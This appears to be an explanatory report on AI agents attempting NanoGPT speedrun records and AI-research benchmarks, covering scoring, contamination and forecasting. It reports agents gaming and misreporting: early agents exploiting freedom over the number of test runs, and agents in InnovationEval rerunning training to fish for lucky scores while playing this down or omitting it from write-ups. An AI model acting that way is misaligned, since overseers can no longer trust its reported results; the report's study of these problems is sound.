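Internet access determines whether a study measures what a model can do with its own knowledge or how well it builds on other people's latest work. Bakouch, an engineer at Prime Intellect, planned to test three levels of access: none, research papers only, and full access including current human records. Full access is closest to how people compete, but it also allows a single published trick to raise every agent's score.

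A budget can limit hours, experiments, dollars or tokens. AI companies' own tests have been small. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic has its models optimise a model on ordinary processors, and on the wall-clock track OpenAI gives its models one H100 for less than a day. A model that learns a lot from its experiments has little chance to show it in such a short test.

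Repeated runs of the same model show how much of a result is due to luck in the search. The scoring rule has to account for luck in individual training runs and stop agents from choosing which runs count. Some of Prime Intellect's early agents exploited the freedom to choose the number of test runs, so its later study fixed that number at eight.

### Two agents with access to public submissions

Prime Intellect's first experiment, published in May 2026, gave two agents full access for two weeks. The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They started from a version of Muon that needs 3,500 steps. Together they made about 10,000 runs on the optimizer track and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The table shows the main results that Prime Intellect considered statistically valid.

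| Session | Claude Code | Codex | What the agents could draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,100 | 3,296 | Public submissions |
| First, after exchanging notes | – | 3,205 | The other agent's best directions |
| New ideas only | No gain | No gain | Ideas that passed a novelty check |
| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 | Both agents' earlier work |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 | The latest human submissions as well |

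Codex improved by 91 steps after the exchange of notes, and the two agents were almost level by the second session. People then overtook both. Bakouch recalls restarting the agents a day or two before publication and telling them to take the previous weeks' human records and improve on them. Opus 4.7 ended at 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

The agent's method therefore took 570 fewer steps than the starting code but only 60 fewer than the best public human result. The 60-step gain is the clearest measure of what the last session added. It probably understates what the agents could do by themselves, because the second session had already reached about 3,040 steps, though that session also used published ideas.

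The human interventions, about 100 in all, affected the result subtly. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions once a run had started. Claude Code found Contra-Muon, the human-made optimizer on which it built its later methods, only because it had stopped working and downloaded the latest submissions when somebody restarted it. Its tendency to stop lost it many hours but also gave it an advantage over Codex.

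The logs also contain research mistakes that a leaderboard would never show. An optimizer usually needs its own learning rate, but the agents sometimes rejected a new optimizer after testing it only at the old one's rate. In the first session they gave up on SOAP, an optimizer that keeps more detailed statistics about the errors than Muon does. By the third session, both agents' best methods used SOAP in part of the model. About 74 hours passed between Codex's first test of NorMuon, which rescales each update after Muon's main calculation, and its first test of MuonEq, which rescales before that calculation.

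Both agents also kept adding components and seldom tried removing any. Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time and readjust some settings, which took about 5 percent of all runs. For Claude Code's last method, this improved the result by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

### 153 runs without the internet

In its second experiment, published in August 2026, Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet connection. The agents received a tuned training script that needs 3,290 steps, and they knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

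To claim a record, an agent had to train its method eight times from fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose this threshold so that a method with a true loss of 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand tries. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for single runs, close to the figures from the XSA submission.

The rule doesn't fully prevent the winner's curse, because an agent can test many methods on the same eight seeds and keep one that happens to do well on those seeds.

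Fable 5 and Opus 5 had the best final results, and they also led when Prime Intellect gave every model's best run the same number of hours, experiments or output tokens. Opus 5 removed 370 steps in 292 experiments, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed 248 in 963. This is evidence about how much each model gains per attempt, but it compares AI models only with each other.

Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models proposed similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. They differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after one poor run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and ran all eight only when the result looked promising. They also retested old failures when the rest of the method had changed.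 Opus 5 set a new best by returning to a setting it had already explored, and one late retest by Fable 5 improved its result by 31 steps.

The instructions overstated how much the loss varies between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured this variation instead of trusting the stated figure, and these runs tended to rank near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that training twice from the same seed gives slightly different losses, but that this difference is much smaller than the difference between seeds. Comparing two methods on a shared seed therefore detects smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

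Agents also saved chip time by using simulations, but the results could be misleading. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used one to search for better coefficients for a calculation inside Muon. The new coefficients looked almost perfect in the simulation, but in real training they raised the loss from 3.28684 to 3.28895, and the agent dropped them.

These are differences in research skill, and they favour the newer models. But when people ask whether AI can do research, they usually mean whether it can come up with a new method, which is a different skill. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the lack of new methods was due to the models' limits or to the contest.

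Access to others' work may matter as much as the choice of model. In May, GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps with public submissions, another agent's notes and two weeks of work. In August, working alone for 1.1 days, it reached 3,234. The May result would have ranked fourth in the August table, where GPT-5.5 came second to last among the entries with a record. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the 284-step difference can't be attributed to internet access alone.

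### The share of the gap closed

The formula behind Prime Intellect's percentages is:

share closed = (starting steps − agent's steps) / (starting steps − human steps)

For Fable 5, this is (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690, or 81.7 percent. This figure depends on both end points, and each is open to question.

The contest accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, but the script needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter test. The human record of 2,600 steps comes from the contest and may not have passed the stricter test, so the two ends of the gap may have been measured under different rules. The table shows how the share changes under other assumptions. The 3,500-step start is from May, and the last row assumes that the human method would also need 40 more steps under the stricter test.

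| Start | Human record | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,290 | 2,600 | 81.7% | 39.4% | 8.1% |
| 3,250 | 2,600 | 80.6% | 35.7% | 2.5% |
| 3,500 | 2,600 | 86.0% | 53.6% | 29.6% |
| 3,290 | 2,640 | 86.8% | 41.8% | 8.6% |

The choice of starting point hardly affects Fable 5's share of the gap, but it changes GPT-5.5's share more than tenfold. Measuring the gap from an older baseline can make a model that has barely improved the code seem to have done reasonably well, because the model gets credit for tuning that people had already done.

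Fable 5 closed 81.7 percent of the gap, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the work it completed. It closed 41 percent in the first 24 hours and needed more than a week for the next 41 percent. If gains keep getting harder, closing the remaining gap of 126 steps could take longer than all the progress so far.

The 2,600-step result was also unconfirmed when Prime Intellect wrote its account, because the maintainer had not yet decided on the submission. If the method turned out to need 2,700 steps, Fable 5's share would be 96 percent.

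Prime Intellect calls this the human record but doesn't name its author or describe how the author worked, so AI involvement should count as unknown. The author may have used AI tools, and could also have copied from the May agents, whose notes, logs and code Prime Intellect had published. In either case, measuring the gap would partly mean comparing AI with AI.

None of the models in the August table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* passed 2,600 steps. The table doesn't include later models such as Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether any of them has.

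The percentage of the gap to the human record that an agent closes can change a lot as that record improves. In METR's cost experiment, Opus 4.8 saved about 1.3 seconds on the wall-clock track, starting from 85.56 seconds. That was 22 percent of the gap to the 79.7-second record of early June 2026, but it is only 3 percent of the gap to the 39.9-second record and less than 2 percent of the gap to the 6.7 seconds that Brunborg announced in October. Studies should therefore give the raw result and the date of the human record alongside any percentage.

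### Short runs, long runs and best runs

Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued the best one if it looked promising. This saves a lot of chip time but makes the published results harder to compare. The table shows the six leading entries after 24 hours and two that were behind them. Kimi K3 appears twice because it ran in two harnesses.

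| Model | Steps after 24 hours (rank) | Final steps (rank) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 (1) | 2,726 (1) | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 (2) | 2,920 (2) | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 (3) | 3,058 (7) | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 (4) | 3,105 (8) | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 (5) | 2,930 (3) | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 (6) | 2,974 (4) | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 (joint 7) | 3,042 (6) | 6.1 |
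| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 (10) | 3,018 (5) | 3.0 |

For the 17 entries with both figures, the rank correlation between first-day order and final order is 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orders. Most of that correlation comes from the two leaders and the weak models at the bottom. Among the entries that finished third to tenth, the correlation is only about 0.1, so their first-day order barely predicted their final order.

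The final order isn't a fair ranking either, because some runs lasted eight times as long as others. Several were also unfinished when Prime Intellect published the table. Sonnet 5 might have overtaken other models if it had run for a third day, or it might have stopped improving.

Stopping weak runs after a day can also discard runs that would have improved later. In July, Bakouch described runs lasting almost six days in which Kimi K2.7 made a breakthrough on the fourth day and overtook Codex. In the August table, the same model is last among the entries with a record, at 3,240 steps after a run of 1.6 days. The agents in the July runs apparently also had access to research papers, so the longer run time may not fully explain the difference.

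Reporting only each model's best agent run overstates its typical performance, a form of the winner's curse. The eight training runs behind each record reduce the effect of luck in the loss, but not luck in the agent's search. Two agent runs of the same model in the same harness were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If that is the average difference and the results are roughly normal, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. The best of three agent runs would then be about 41 steps better than the model's average, and the best of eight about 68 steps better. A model with eight runs would therefore appear about 27 steps better than an equally good model with three, which is about 4 percent of the gap.

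A model's best run shows what it can achieve given several tries, but a forecaster needs the average and spread of each model's runs to tell whether one model is better than another. Opus 5 was 135 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours. If each result is the best of three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 51 steps, so Opus 5's lead is probably real. Sonnet 5's lead of 60 steps over Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level would need about a dozen runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 50 steps between their averages.

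### Models that remember the answers

Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. METR saw this when it first ran agents from record 12, a five-minute record from November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote in its log, "Let me apply known speedrun improvements." It then added the value embeddings from record 14 and later the low-precision arithmetic from record 19, which it called a known big speedup. The agent was supposed to discover these changes itself, so its result was contaminated.

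GPT-5.5 was harder to judge because it never mentioned remembering anything but made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. It may have remembered those changes or come up with them independently. METR couldn't tell which, and didn't use any of the runs that started from record 12 as evidence.

METR also asked the models about recent records. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could both name specific ones, including records 13, 14 and 18. None of the models it asked, including Opus 4.8, showed any knowledge of records after number 78, the starting point for METR's main experiment. This was expected for most of the models, because their training data ended before record 78 was set in March 2026. The test mattered most for Opus 4.8, whose training data ran until May.

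Passing such a test makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that fails to list the records may still write the right code when it sees the old script. Two other checks are reading the logs and comparing the agent's changes with later records, although GPT-5.5's case shows that a match can be ambiguous. The safest method is to start from code published after the model's training data ended.

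Contamination is also possible in the August experiment. Early submissions to the optimizer track were public by spring 2026, as were Prime Intellect's own logs from May, so the newest models may have trained on some of them. Prime Intellect acknowledges that its models' training data ended at different dates, which gives some of them knowledge of papers that others lack. This could explain part of a newer model's advantage. Knowledge of the methods that beat this particular baseline would be contamination, but knowledge of the general literature would not, since human researchers read it too.

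### Reproducing old records

Earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (June 2025) tested whether agents could repeat what people had done. Its score is the share of the gap between one record and the next that an agent closes, averaged over 19 tests. Every record counts equally, so recovering all of a ten-second gain scores as much as recovering all of the first gain, which was more than 13 minutes.

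The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They combined each model with five search methods and six levels of help, and repeated everything three times. They made 6,840 runs in total, and an agent could try up to 20 versions of the code in each run.

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 percent of the next record's speedup on average. With an outline of that record's code, o3-mini recovered about 40 percent, and with a text description and a short paper as well, it reached 46 percent in the best case. DeepSeek-R1, however, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it wrote faulty code when it attempted the more complex changes.

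Agents also had trouble building on their own work. In a separate test, o3-mini had all the hints but had to continue from the code it had written for the previous record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third.

In the August 2026 experiment, agents improved their own code for days without hints, and Fable 5 ran 811 experiments. Comparing these results with the 2025 benchmark exaggerates the models' progress, because the 2026 agents also had far larger budgets and the optimizer track leaves less of the code for them to break. Repeating the 2025 benchmark with current models wouldn't show clearly how much they have improved either. Its records all date from before June 2025, and METR's runs from record 12 suggest that a test without hints would now partly measure how well models remember those records.

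*NanoGPT-Bench*, from the AI company Intology, covers a longer stretch of progress in a single test. Agents get about 2.7 days on eight H100s, without internet access, to match five months of human progress on the speedrun. They recovered 9.3 percent of that progress.

The 9.3 percent score isn't comparable to Fable 5's 81.7 percent, because the tests use different gaps and probably different models and tracks. If people made steady progress over the five months, they took about two weeks to close 9.3 percent of the gap, so the agents progressed faster than the contest did during their run. At the same pace, the same improvement would have counted as 46 percent of a one-month gap. The low score does show that the agents were far from replacing five months of work by a whole community, which is harder than matching one person for three days.

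### Checking a study's design

Someone planning a study like these, or deciding how much to trust one, can go through the following points:

- **Starting code.** It should be newer than the training data of every model in the study. If it isn't, the researchers should ask each model about later records before the runs and search the logs for signs of recall afterwards. They should also list the AI-credited changes the code already contains.
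- **Access.** The report should state whether agents could read papers, current submissions or each other's notes. Running the same model with and without access shows how much it depends on other people's work.
- **Budget.** Results at several equal budgets are better than one final score, and hours, experiments and dollars should each have their own comparison.
- **Repeated runs.** The researchers should publish the number of runs for each model and the result of every one, including those they stopped early. The average and the best run answer different questions.
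- **Scoring.** Agents shouldn't be able to edit the scoring code or choose the number of test runs. Somebody should re-run the winning methods on seeds that played no part in the search.
- **Interventions.** The log should include every restart and reminder, along with any new information the agent received as a result.
- **Human end point.** A percentage of human progress needs the raw scores, the date of the human record, whether the contest has accepted it, and what is known about its author's use of AI.
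- **Human participants.** A claim that agents are better than people needs people who start from the same code under the same limits. Without them, the study can rank AI models and track their improvement, but its comparison with people is only as good as the public record.

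## From leaderboard results to forecasts of automated AI research

A forecaster who reads that an AI system leads a speedrun usually wants to know whether AI can speed up AI research in general. The record supports that conclusion only if it is valid and reflects ability rather than a large number of attempts. The improvements must also work on models as large as the ones AI companies sell. AI systems must be able to do the research work that a speedrun leaves out, and the work they speed up must account for enough of the time or money spent on research to matter.

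### Whether gains carry over to larger models

The best evidence that speedrun improvements transfer to larger models is Muon, the optimizer from the speedrun's third record. It first succeeded on a model with about 124 million parameters, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are far larger, later adopted it. But Muon is one idea from nearly 100 records, most of them set by people, and it is famous partly because it transferred.

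An 80-second run on eight H100s takes fewer than about 10^18 arithmetic operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses 1.3 × 10^22 for the models of 2023, more than 10,000 times as much. It describes the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where training that took compute C with the old method takes C/f(C) with the new one. A speedrun measures this gain correctly if f is the same at every scale, but it can greatly overstate or understate the gain at larger scales if f changes with C.

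To find out which methods depend on scale, the researchers trained small language models, swapped individual methods in and out, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The researchers extrapolated that, at 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. This switch and a better balance between model size and amount of data together made up 88 percent of the total efficiency gain on a log scale.

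These large-scale figures are uncertain because the biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter of the speedrun model's. The small-scale results still help interpret a leaderboard. The choice between two older optimizers, SGD and Adam, made about the same proportional difference at every size tested. If Muon's advantage also stays about the same across sizes, its success on larger models is less surprising.

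A speedrun also filters out methods that help only at scale. Suppose a method needs 11 percent more compute than the old one at speedrun scale (f = 0.9), but f grows in proportion to C^0.05. The method would lose to the old one in every speedrun, yet at 10,000 times the compute it would need about 30 percent less than the old one. Other changes help only small runs. Removing a fixed one-second delay shortens an 80-second run by more than 1 percent but makes no measurable difference to a run that lasts a month.

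Gains can also overlap. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining them gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A company whose training code already contains similar improvements may therefore get much less from a speedrun record than the leaderboard suggests.

The direct test is to train models of several sizes with and without the change and see whether the gain grows, holds or shrinks as size increases. OpenRSI, an open research project, has previewed a test like this for optimizers, with six models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. A full run takes 18,432 H100-hours, and the plan lists 2,932 for the largest model. At $2.50 per H100-hour, these cost about $46,000 and $7,300, while an 80-second speedrun costs less than 50 cents. Few entrants will pay for such a test. The speedrun also has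 a track for a model three times as large, which is a cheap partial substitute but covers only a tiny part of the gap in scale.

### What a speedrun leaves out

Speedrun entrants get a goal, an exact metric, working code and a result within minutes. Researchers at an AI company often have to choose the problem, decide how to measure success, and judge whether to stop after one expensive experiment disappoints. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. A speedrun record is evidence about a few of those tasks at most.

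It also concerns only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests the next stage by giving agents ten hours on one H100 to turn such a model into a useful assistant.

TasteVal, the benchmark in which AI models and experts design experiments for a fixed coding agent, gives some idea of how much a ready-made metric helps. Jaffe and Sherburn changed four of its eight tasks so that the models no longer had the scoring program, the validation data or their own scores. Opus 5.0 used experimental compute 1.12 times as efficiently as the best expert on the original versions of those tasks, and 0.54 times as efficiently on the changed versions. The figure for the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

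With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts still had the metric. But the models' behaviour suggests why the metric matters. Both built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 4.5 mostly took its test data from its own training data, so its test results often predicted the real score poorly.

Other tests leave even more to the agent. In FrontierML, from November 2026, agents have 12 hours and H100 chips for each of 25 research challenges, and must develop their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Only two have been done so far,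 and a related article states the conclusion in its title, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

### Results from InnovationEval and TasteVal

In InnovationEval, also from Epoch AI, agents try to discover a new method as good as one that human researchers recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

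Fable 5 found no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. At equal training time, the part of its method that the task allowed achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from existing techniques. Epoch AI therefore answers the question in the title with "not yet".

Both agents also re-ran nearly identical training to get lucky scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Keeping the best score from such reruns causes the same winner's curse that inflated scores on the CIFAR-10 speedrun, so a person has to check every result.

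Knowing the answer was not enough to fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. Even with the paper's text, Fable 5 did not match the original score. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

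TasteVal seems at first to suggest the opposite, because Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times the efficiency. The table compares these tests with the speedrun.

| Test | What the agent must produce | Budget per run | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer track, August 2026 | A method that needs fewer steps | No common limit | Public human record | Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap |
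| TasteVal | Experiments that improve a given score | 40 H100-hours | Best of at least two experts per task | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient |
| InnovationEval | A new training method | 3,000 GPU-hours | One published method | At most 15% of its gain |
| FrontierML | Experiments and metrics | 12 hours | Fixed target | All five models fell short |

Agents did worse on tasks that gave them less to work with. This pattern is only suggestive because the tests used different models and comparisons. Fable 5 provides a more direct contrast, since it led the optimizer track in Prime Intellect's runs but found nothing useful in InnovationEval. Lack of compute can't easily explain this, because Fable 5 had more in InnovationEval than the roughly 1,700 chip-hours (8.7 days on eight chips) it used in Prime Intellect's runs.

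A likelier explanation is that the two gaps consist of different kinds of improvement. On the optimizer track, many small improvements separate the starting code from the human record, so an agent can close much of the gap by tuning and combining known methods. The gap in InnovationEval comes from one new method in one paper. That paper may be unusually hard to match, so testing a second one could lead to a different conclusion.

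The TasteVal and speedrun results differ partly because the agents had to beat different people. TasteVal's experts worked alone with 40 chip-hours, while a community spent months on the speedrun record. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in Prime Intellect's August table.

The tests gave similar results on new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It labelled none as "invented", meaning that some structural part had no precedent in the literature, and found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' final submissions contained none either. With 40 chip-hours, they also mostly combined known methods, so the lack of inventions isn't evidence of a difference between AI and human researchers here. InnovationEval is better evidence of a difference because people produced SDPO, although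 nobody knows how many other human teams tried and failed to find something as good.

TasteVal also shows why a leaderboard could miss a capability shift. The compute efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of compute used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Because a leaderboard shows final scores, its trend could look steady while the compute needed to reach those scores fell quickly.

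### How much one faster step speeds up the whole

Even a real and transferable improvement affects only part of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple example in which training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If the parts start out equal and AI makes the second one ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Improving the second part alone could never more than double it. A 1 percent improvement in the second part raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent after the tenfold gain.

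The economists call the result a growth spurt, in which progress is fast until the part that AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the cost. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as they are in a speedrun. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A chip routine that already runs at half of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, and two of the four AI-credited wall-clock records up to March 2026 were improvements to such routines.

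The same arithmetic applies to researchers' time. If tuning small training runs takes 10 percent of a project and AI makes the tuning twice as fast, the project finishes 5 percent sooner. This may understate the benefit, because researchers can reorganise a project to do more of the work that AI speeds up.

Experiments may be the tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. If a company already has more ideas than it can test, an AI system helps far more by learning more from each experiment than by producing thousands of new ideas. TasteVal's measure of compute efficiency is therefore more relevant to a forecast than the number of speedrun records.

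Some forecasts concern the stronger claim that AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15 percent for each one-point increase in AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 percent per point, though this figure seems to be rising. AI can therefore speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

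When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The change also raised, from 51 to 88 percent, the probability that better research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that efficiency grows as fast in company research as on eight easily scored tasks, and that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as fast as skill at designing experiments.

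### Updating on two kinds of record

A forecaster can combine these considerations by comparing how probable a record is with and without a capability shift. In this example, an AI attempt is worth five human attempts if a shift has occurred and is still worth one if it hasn't. A shift also makes AI gains more likely to hold on larger models. The forecaster starts with a 20 percent probability of a shift.

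In one case, a company takes a record by tuning settings, after 9,000 attempts compared with 1,000 by people. In the other, an AI system takes a record without human direction after 100 attempts compared with 1,000 by people, and the improvement holds on larger models. Those 100 attempts would cost $1,500 at the $15 per attempt that GPT-5.5 cost in METR's experiment.

The chance of leading follows from each side's share of the attempts, with each AI attempt counted five times if there was a shift. The chance that a leading entry has the stated kind of gain is a judgement. In the example, that chance is 80 percent without a shift and 60 percent with one for tuning, and 20 percent without a shift and 50 percent with one for a gain that transfers.

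The calculation also has to allow for publicity. When five companies make similar efforts in separate contests, the forecaster will hear about a record if any of them succeeds. If each effort has probability p of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^5.

| | Tuning record, heavy search | Cheap record that transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leading: no shift / shift | 90% / 98% | 9% / 33% |
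| Chance of this kind of gain, given a lead | 80% / 60% | 20% / 50% |
| Chance of both, for one effort | 72% / 59% | 1.8% / 17% |
| Chance of at least one in five efforts | 99.8% / 98.8% | 8.8% / 60% |
| Likelihood ratio for a shift | 0.99 | 6.8 |
| Probability of a shift afterwards | 20% | 63% |

The tuning record does not change the forecast, because somebody was almost certain to have such a record to announce whether or not AI had improved. The record that took few resources and transfers raises the probability from 20 to 63 percent, or from 50 to 87 percent for a forecaster who started higher because of TasteVal's trend.

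The size of the update depends on the assumptions in the table. If 40 percent of AI gains transferred even without a shift, the probability would rise to only 47 percent. If 50 companies had tried instead of five, it would rise to 29 percent. If the forecaster had picked one company's effort before knowing the result, no correction for publicity would apply, and the probability would reach 70 percent.

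Doubt about authorship weakens the evidence too. Suppose the forecaster is only 70 percent sure that the AI system worked without direction, and would ignore the record if a person had guided it. The probability of a shift is then 0.7 × 63 + 0.3 × 20, or about 50 percent.

A shift in this ability does not guarantee faster research. Suppose the forecaster wants to know whether AI will double the pace of research at a leading company by the end of 2028, and puts the probability at 40 percent if there was a shift and 25 percent if there wasn't. The cheap record then raises the overall forecast from 28 to 34 percent. The two conditional probabilities are close because of the missing tasks and the bottlenecks, and a forecaster who considers those less serious would raise the forecast by more.

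### Records that share a lineage

Suppose two more records follow within a month, each from the same AI system and each a refinement of the same new method. Multiplying the ratio of 6.8 by itself for every record would give more than 300 and a 99 percent probability of a shift. This is a mistake, because once the first record exists, the next two are much easier to get. The correct calculation uses the probability of each record given the ones before it:

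P(R₁, R₂, R₃) = P(R₁) × P(R₂ given R₁) × P(R₃ given R₁ and R₂)

If each follow-up record had an 80 percent chance of occurring without a shift and a 90 percent chance with one, each would contribute a ratio of only 1.125. The three records together would then have a ratio of 8.6, and the probability of a shift would be 68 percent, 5 points higher than after the first record alone.

Records from different companies or contests can also share a lineage. The best results from Prime Intellect's two May agents both built on Contra-Muon, so they were partly the same result. A forecaster who treated XSA's success in Parameter Golf and its later NanoGPT record as separate discoveries would have counted one idea twice. A second record adds much more evidence if it comes from a different AI system, uses an unrelated method, and starts from code without the first system's changes.

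### Wording a forecasting question

"Will an AI system set a NanoGPT record in the next six months?" is a poor question for detecting a change in AI ability. The wall-clock table lists three records credited to AI systems in roughly the six months after Hiverge's. At that rate, the chance of at least one in another six months would be 95 percent even if ability stayed the same. A "yes" could therefore raise the odds that ability had changed by a factor of at most 1.05.

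A more useful question has different probabilities with and without a shift, and leaves little to argue about afterwards. For example:

> Will an AI system submit a record to the NanoGPT optimizer track between 1 January and 30 June 2027 that meets all these conditions by 30 September 2027?
>
> - The contest's maintainer has accepted it.
> - Nobody gave the system ideas, new results or a choice of method after the search began. Restarts after a crash are allowed.
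> - Model fees and chip time for the whole search, including failed and parallel runs, cost at most $10,000.
> - Someone outside the search has trained the old and new methods 20 times each, on fresh seeds and for the new record's number of steps, and the new method's average loss is lower (p < 0.01).

The optimizer track suits this question because its rules exclude lookup tables. The authorship condition would exclude Prime Intellect's May result, which involved human direction. The budget has to cover parallel runs, or a company could run twenty $10,000 searches and submit the best one.

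If single runs vary by about 0.0013 in loss, as Prime Intellect's threshold implies, 20 runs of each method have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about that size. Prime Intellect's runs averaged 1.4 chip-hours each, so these 40 runs would cost about $140 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Whoever writes the question should arrange the re-runs in advance. Otherwise, the question could resolve to "no" merely because nobody did them.

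The deadline for checking is separate because acceptance can take time. The question should also name who decides disputed cases and say what happens if the contest closes or changes its target loss. Cancelling the question is usually better than resolving it to "no", because neither event is evidence about AI.

Whether the new method transfers to larger models needs a separate question, conditional on a "yes" to the first. By the end of 2027, will the new method reach the same loss as the old one with at least 5 percent less compute, on a model with at least a billion parameters? Both methods need equally careful tuning at the larger size, including a separately tuned learning rate for each.
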